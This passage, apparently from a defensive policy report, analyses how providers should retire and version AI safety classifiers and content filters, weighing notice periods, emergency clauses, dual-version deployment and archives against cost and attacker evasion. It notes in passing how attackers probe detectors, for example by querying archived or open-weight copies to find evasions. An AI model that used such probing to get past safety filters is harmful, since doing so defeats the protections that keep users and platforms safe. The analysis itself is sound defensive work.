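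Attackers can also probe the successor while the old version is still running. If they keep searching at the same rate, the chance that nobody has evaded the successor after 183 days is e^(−1.83), or 16%. By then the provider may have released a newer version in response. A customer who moves to the newest version on the last day would pay about $760 a day. One who moves to the successor named in the original notice would pay about $1,035, more than the $1,000 cost of never replacing the detector.

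Short notice may make each replacement more expensive, because customers have to interrupt other work or pay for hurried testing. The next table shows how doubling C to $40,000 would affect three groups with different losses.

| Daily loss after evasion | 14 exposed days, normal C | 14 exposed days, double C | 197 exposed days, normal C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | $206 | $382 | $233 |
| $1,000 | $298 | $474 | $731 |
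| $4,000 | $667 | $842 | $2,721 |

Six months' notice adds $27 to the daily cost for a firm that loses only $250 a day, while a rushed replacement adds $176. A rushed replacement is well worth the extra cost for a public forum that loses $4,000 a day. A provider could set an early deadline for customers under heavy attack and a later one for the rest, if it can tell the two groups apart and afford to run both versions.

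### Emergency clauses

An emergency clause lets a provider keep a long notice period for ordinary retirements and shorten it when attackers are exploiting a version. Most of the burden falls on customers, who have to test the replacement in a hurry. Customers who pin a version keep the same detector in normal times, but they have to be ready to switch at any moment, which some hospitals and banks may be unable to do.

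If an emergency retirement clause is vague, the provider may never use it, because nobody can show that an evasion was serious enough to require it, or may use it to retire a version that is merely inconvenient to maintain. Stating the trigger and a minimum notice period in advance would make both less likely. For example, a provider could promise 14 days' notice if it finds an evasion in the traffic of several customers and cannot block it any other way.

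The provider must also decide what happens to customers who miss the deadline. On Bedrock, AWS does not migrate them automatically, and their requests fail. If the forum in the earlier example publishes messages when its detector returns an error, all 50 daily threats get through. If it holds unchecked messages, 1,000 people a day wait for a human reviewer. Moving the forum automatically to the new version at its old threshold would let 14 threats through each day, which is more than the previous 5 but far fewer than 50.

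Customers can have their software check for shutdown dates. OpenAI includes an optional shutdown date in the model information that programs can request, so a site could warn its staff weeks ahead or switch to a tested replacement.

A less disruptive emergency measure is to leave the pinned version unchanged and add a rule in front of it that blocks only the known evasion. The provider does the work, and customers' results change only for inputs that match the rule. This suits a malware file or a jailbreak that many people copy, but not a humanizer's output. Attackers may also find variations that the rule misses, as they did in the CAITLYN test.

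### A stable interface over a changing detector

A provider can change a detector while keeping its name, categories and score format fixed. Customers then don't have to rewrite code, and attackers have to adapt to a detector that keeps changing. But the provider has to keep scores comparable between versions, and customers who pin a version are no longer guaranteed the same result for the same input.

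Microsoft's content filters for its hosted OpenAI models appear to work this way. *Updates to content filtering* (Donoher, 2025) describes a prompt containing reports of workplace incidents, some with injuries. In July the filter blocked the prompt about 60% of the time for suspected self-harm. A few weeks later it passed consistently, although Donoher had changed neither the prompt nor the settings. A volunteer moderator on Microsoft's forum replied that the company publishes no changelog for the filter and can tune its classifiers without changing the interface version.

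In *Content Filter Severity Downgrade*, Lee (2026) reported something similar from LG Electronics. The filter had blocked a request for recent IT news as high-severity violence, but later began to rate it low and let it through. Microsoft's support staff supplied settings that blocked sensitive prompts, but didn't say in their published summary whether the model had changed.

If the filter did change, both customers probably benefited, since the blocked requests look harmless. But neither could tell whether the change was a correction or a fault, or predict whether the old behaviour would return. A version number in every response and a public changelog would solve much of this problem without requiring the provider to keep old versions running. Hartmann and colleagues criticise OpenAI's moderation service because the model behind omni-moderation-latest may change, although customers can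 also pin the 2024 version.

The classifier needs a version number of its own, separate from the interface's. In October 2024, Microsoft's *What's new in Azure AI Content Safety* announced the retirement of all but three interface versions. (It gave the retirement date as 28 January 2024, presumably meaning 2025.) An interface version fixes only the form of requests and responses, so a customer who pins one may still get a different classifier.

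Old categories also can't always be carried over to a new version. When Rekognition moved to version 7, AWS published tables for converting the old labels. "Drug Products" and "Tobacco Products" both became "Products" under "Drugs & Tobacco". A shop that allowed pictures of cigarettes but not of drugs could no longer separate the two using that label alone, even with a conversion program.

Customers with unusual rules can add a small model that adjusts a general detector's results, but it may no longer work well when the detector changes. AWS calls these models adapters, and Rekognition customers can have them retrained automatically for each new version. But an adapter trained on a few dozen sample images may behave differently after retraining, so the customer still has to test it.

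### Running both versions together

During a transition, a provider or customer can run both the old and new versions on every input and flag any input that either version flags. This catches inputs that evade only one version and keeps detections that the update would have lost. Customers who pin the old version keep all its flags, but they also get new ones.

If the forum ran its old version at 0.5 and its new one at 0.3, the pair would miss at most 3 threats a day. They would flag between 38 and 66 harmless messages, depending on how much their mistakes overlap, compared with 38 for the old version alone and 28 for the new one. Running both also means paying for twice the computing and for reviewing the extra flags.

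The benefit depends on ρ, the share of old evasions that also work on the new version. If ρ is 90%, adding the new version stops only a tenth of them. Attackers can also probe the pair as if it were a single detector, and the attacks that Nasr and colleagues built got past combinations of several filters. The arrangement needs an end date because the old version's false positives continue for as long as its flags count.

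AWS offers two versions side by side in its Guardrails tiers, and Google does the same with text moderation. Offering both gives no such protection, because each customer uses only one.

A customer who only wants to compare versions can let one make the decisions and record the other's scores. This saves staff time because the second version creates no extra flags to review. If the new version makes the decisions, an evasion that works only on the old one immediately stops being useful.

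### Archived versions for audits and appeals

An archived version runs only when someone needs to check an old decision or measurement. Storing it and keeping it working should cost the provider far less than serving live traffic. Customers who pinned the version can still reproduce old results but have to use a newer one for new decisions.

A working copy can also reveal undocumented behaviour. Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective read only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit missing from its published documentation. Someone appealing a decision about a long comment would need to know this, and an investigator could discover it by changing the text after that point and seeing that the score stayed the same. The archive should therefore keep the whole system, including the code that prepares inputs.

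An archive can help attackers if anyone can query it. They could use it to search for evasions without being noticed, then try them on the current version. A provider can limit this risk by restricting access to auditors, researchers and people with an open appeal, and by running tests for them instead of giving them the model.

The archive may also disappear if the provider shuts down or loses interest in the product. Hartmann and colleagues ask Jigsaw to release Perspective's model versions and annotation guidelines, and suggest that an outside body could take over retired tools. They cite Dynabench, a testing platform that Meta transferred to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022 instead of closing it. Publishing a retired detector's weights would preserve it most securely, but would also give attackers a substitute on which to develop attacks against its successor, so a closed archive is safer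 while the two detectors remain similar.

Some providers instead sell continued access to a retired version. OpenAI may offer dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, and Bedrock allows private arrangements between customers and model makers. The general public can no longer probe the version, but evasions that attackers saved earlier still work if the customer uses it for live decisions. In that case, the arrangement extends the version's service life for one customer rather than archiving it.

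### Retirement triggered by measured evasion

A provider could also base the retirement date on evidence of evasion. It would test each version regularly with new attacks, examine samples of live traffic and collect reports from customers. The provider has to pay for the tests, and customers can't be sure when a version will be shut down, but those who pin a version that few people attack might keep it for years.

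The harm an evasion causes is a better trigger for emergency retirement than its existence. Testers can often find an evasion within a few dozen queries, as they did in the AgentDojo tests, so a provider that replaced a version whenever they succeeded might have to replace it on the first day. As with scheduled replacement, a new version is worthwhile only if the evasion's daily loss is more than λC, which is $200 in the worked example. An evasion that costs customers $50 a day would not justify a release unless it spread and the loss grew to, say, $1,000 a day.

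If a provider retired a version only when its measurements showed harm, attackers would eventually find an evasion that the measurements missed, and the version would stay in service indefinitely at a loss of $1,000 a day. A maximum service life limits this damage. The provider also has a reason to measure too little, because it must pay for a new version if it finds harm, so customers may want an outside tester to run the checks.

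### Matching the options to where a detector runs

The provider's control over old copies determines which of these options it can enforce.

| Option | Hosted service | Installed software | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency retirement | Provider can switch the version off | Possible only if the software accepts remote commands or needs updates | Provider can only warn users |
| Stable interface, changing detector | Provider can update everyone at once | Works while customers accept updates | Each customer must install the new weights |
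| Both versions together | Works, at extra computing cost | Works, but slows customers' machines | Works, but attackers can test the same pair offline |
| Archived version | Provider or a custodian must keep it running | Anyone can keep the program and its rules | Anyone can keep a copy |
| Measured evasion as trigger | Provider can sample traffic if its privacy rules allow | Depends on customers sending reports or samples | Depends on users and outside researchers |

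A hosted service under heavy attack can meet most of the needs described here with a fixed maximum life for each version, an emergency clause with a defined trigger, and a closed archive. Running the old and new versions together for a few weeks can help customers who cannot switch at once. A service that few people attack needs a short maximum life less and can give longer notice.

Installed software needs a way to expire. According to *ClamAV 0.94.x end of life* (corbet, 2009), the ClamAV project announced in October 2009 that a special signature would disable installations older than version 0.95 from 15 April 2010. This prevents attackers from exploiting an old engine, but a mail server whose scanner stops must either deliver mail unchecked or hold it. For version 0.103, the team chose the milder method of blocking new signatures. Snyder lists reminders that the team sent beforehand,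 in August 2024 and March 2025.

Customers can also set their own age limit. ClamAV has an option that prevents the scanner from starting if its signatures are older than a chosen number of days. A company could set this to a week and have a second scanner ready, so that it would not unknowingly rely on an old product if its update connection broke.

When a model's weights are published, a retirement notice binds only the companies that host the model. On 10 February 2026, Groq, which runs open-weight models for customers, announced that it would shut down the filter Llama Guard 4 on 5 March, 23 days later, and recommended gpt-oss-safeguard-20b as a replacement. Customers who needed more time could run Llama Guard 4 on their own computers or find another host, and attackers could keep testing against their own copies. Each organisation that uses such a model therefore has to choose its own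 retirement date and watch for evasions that the original developer may never hear about.
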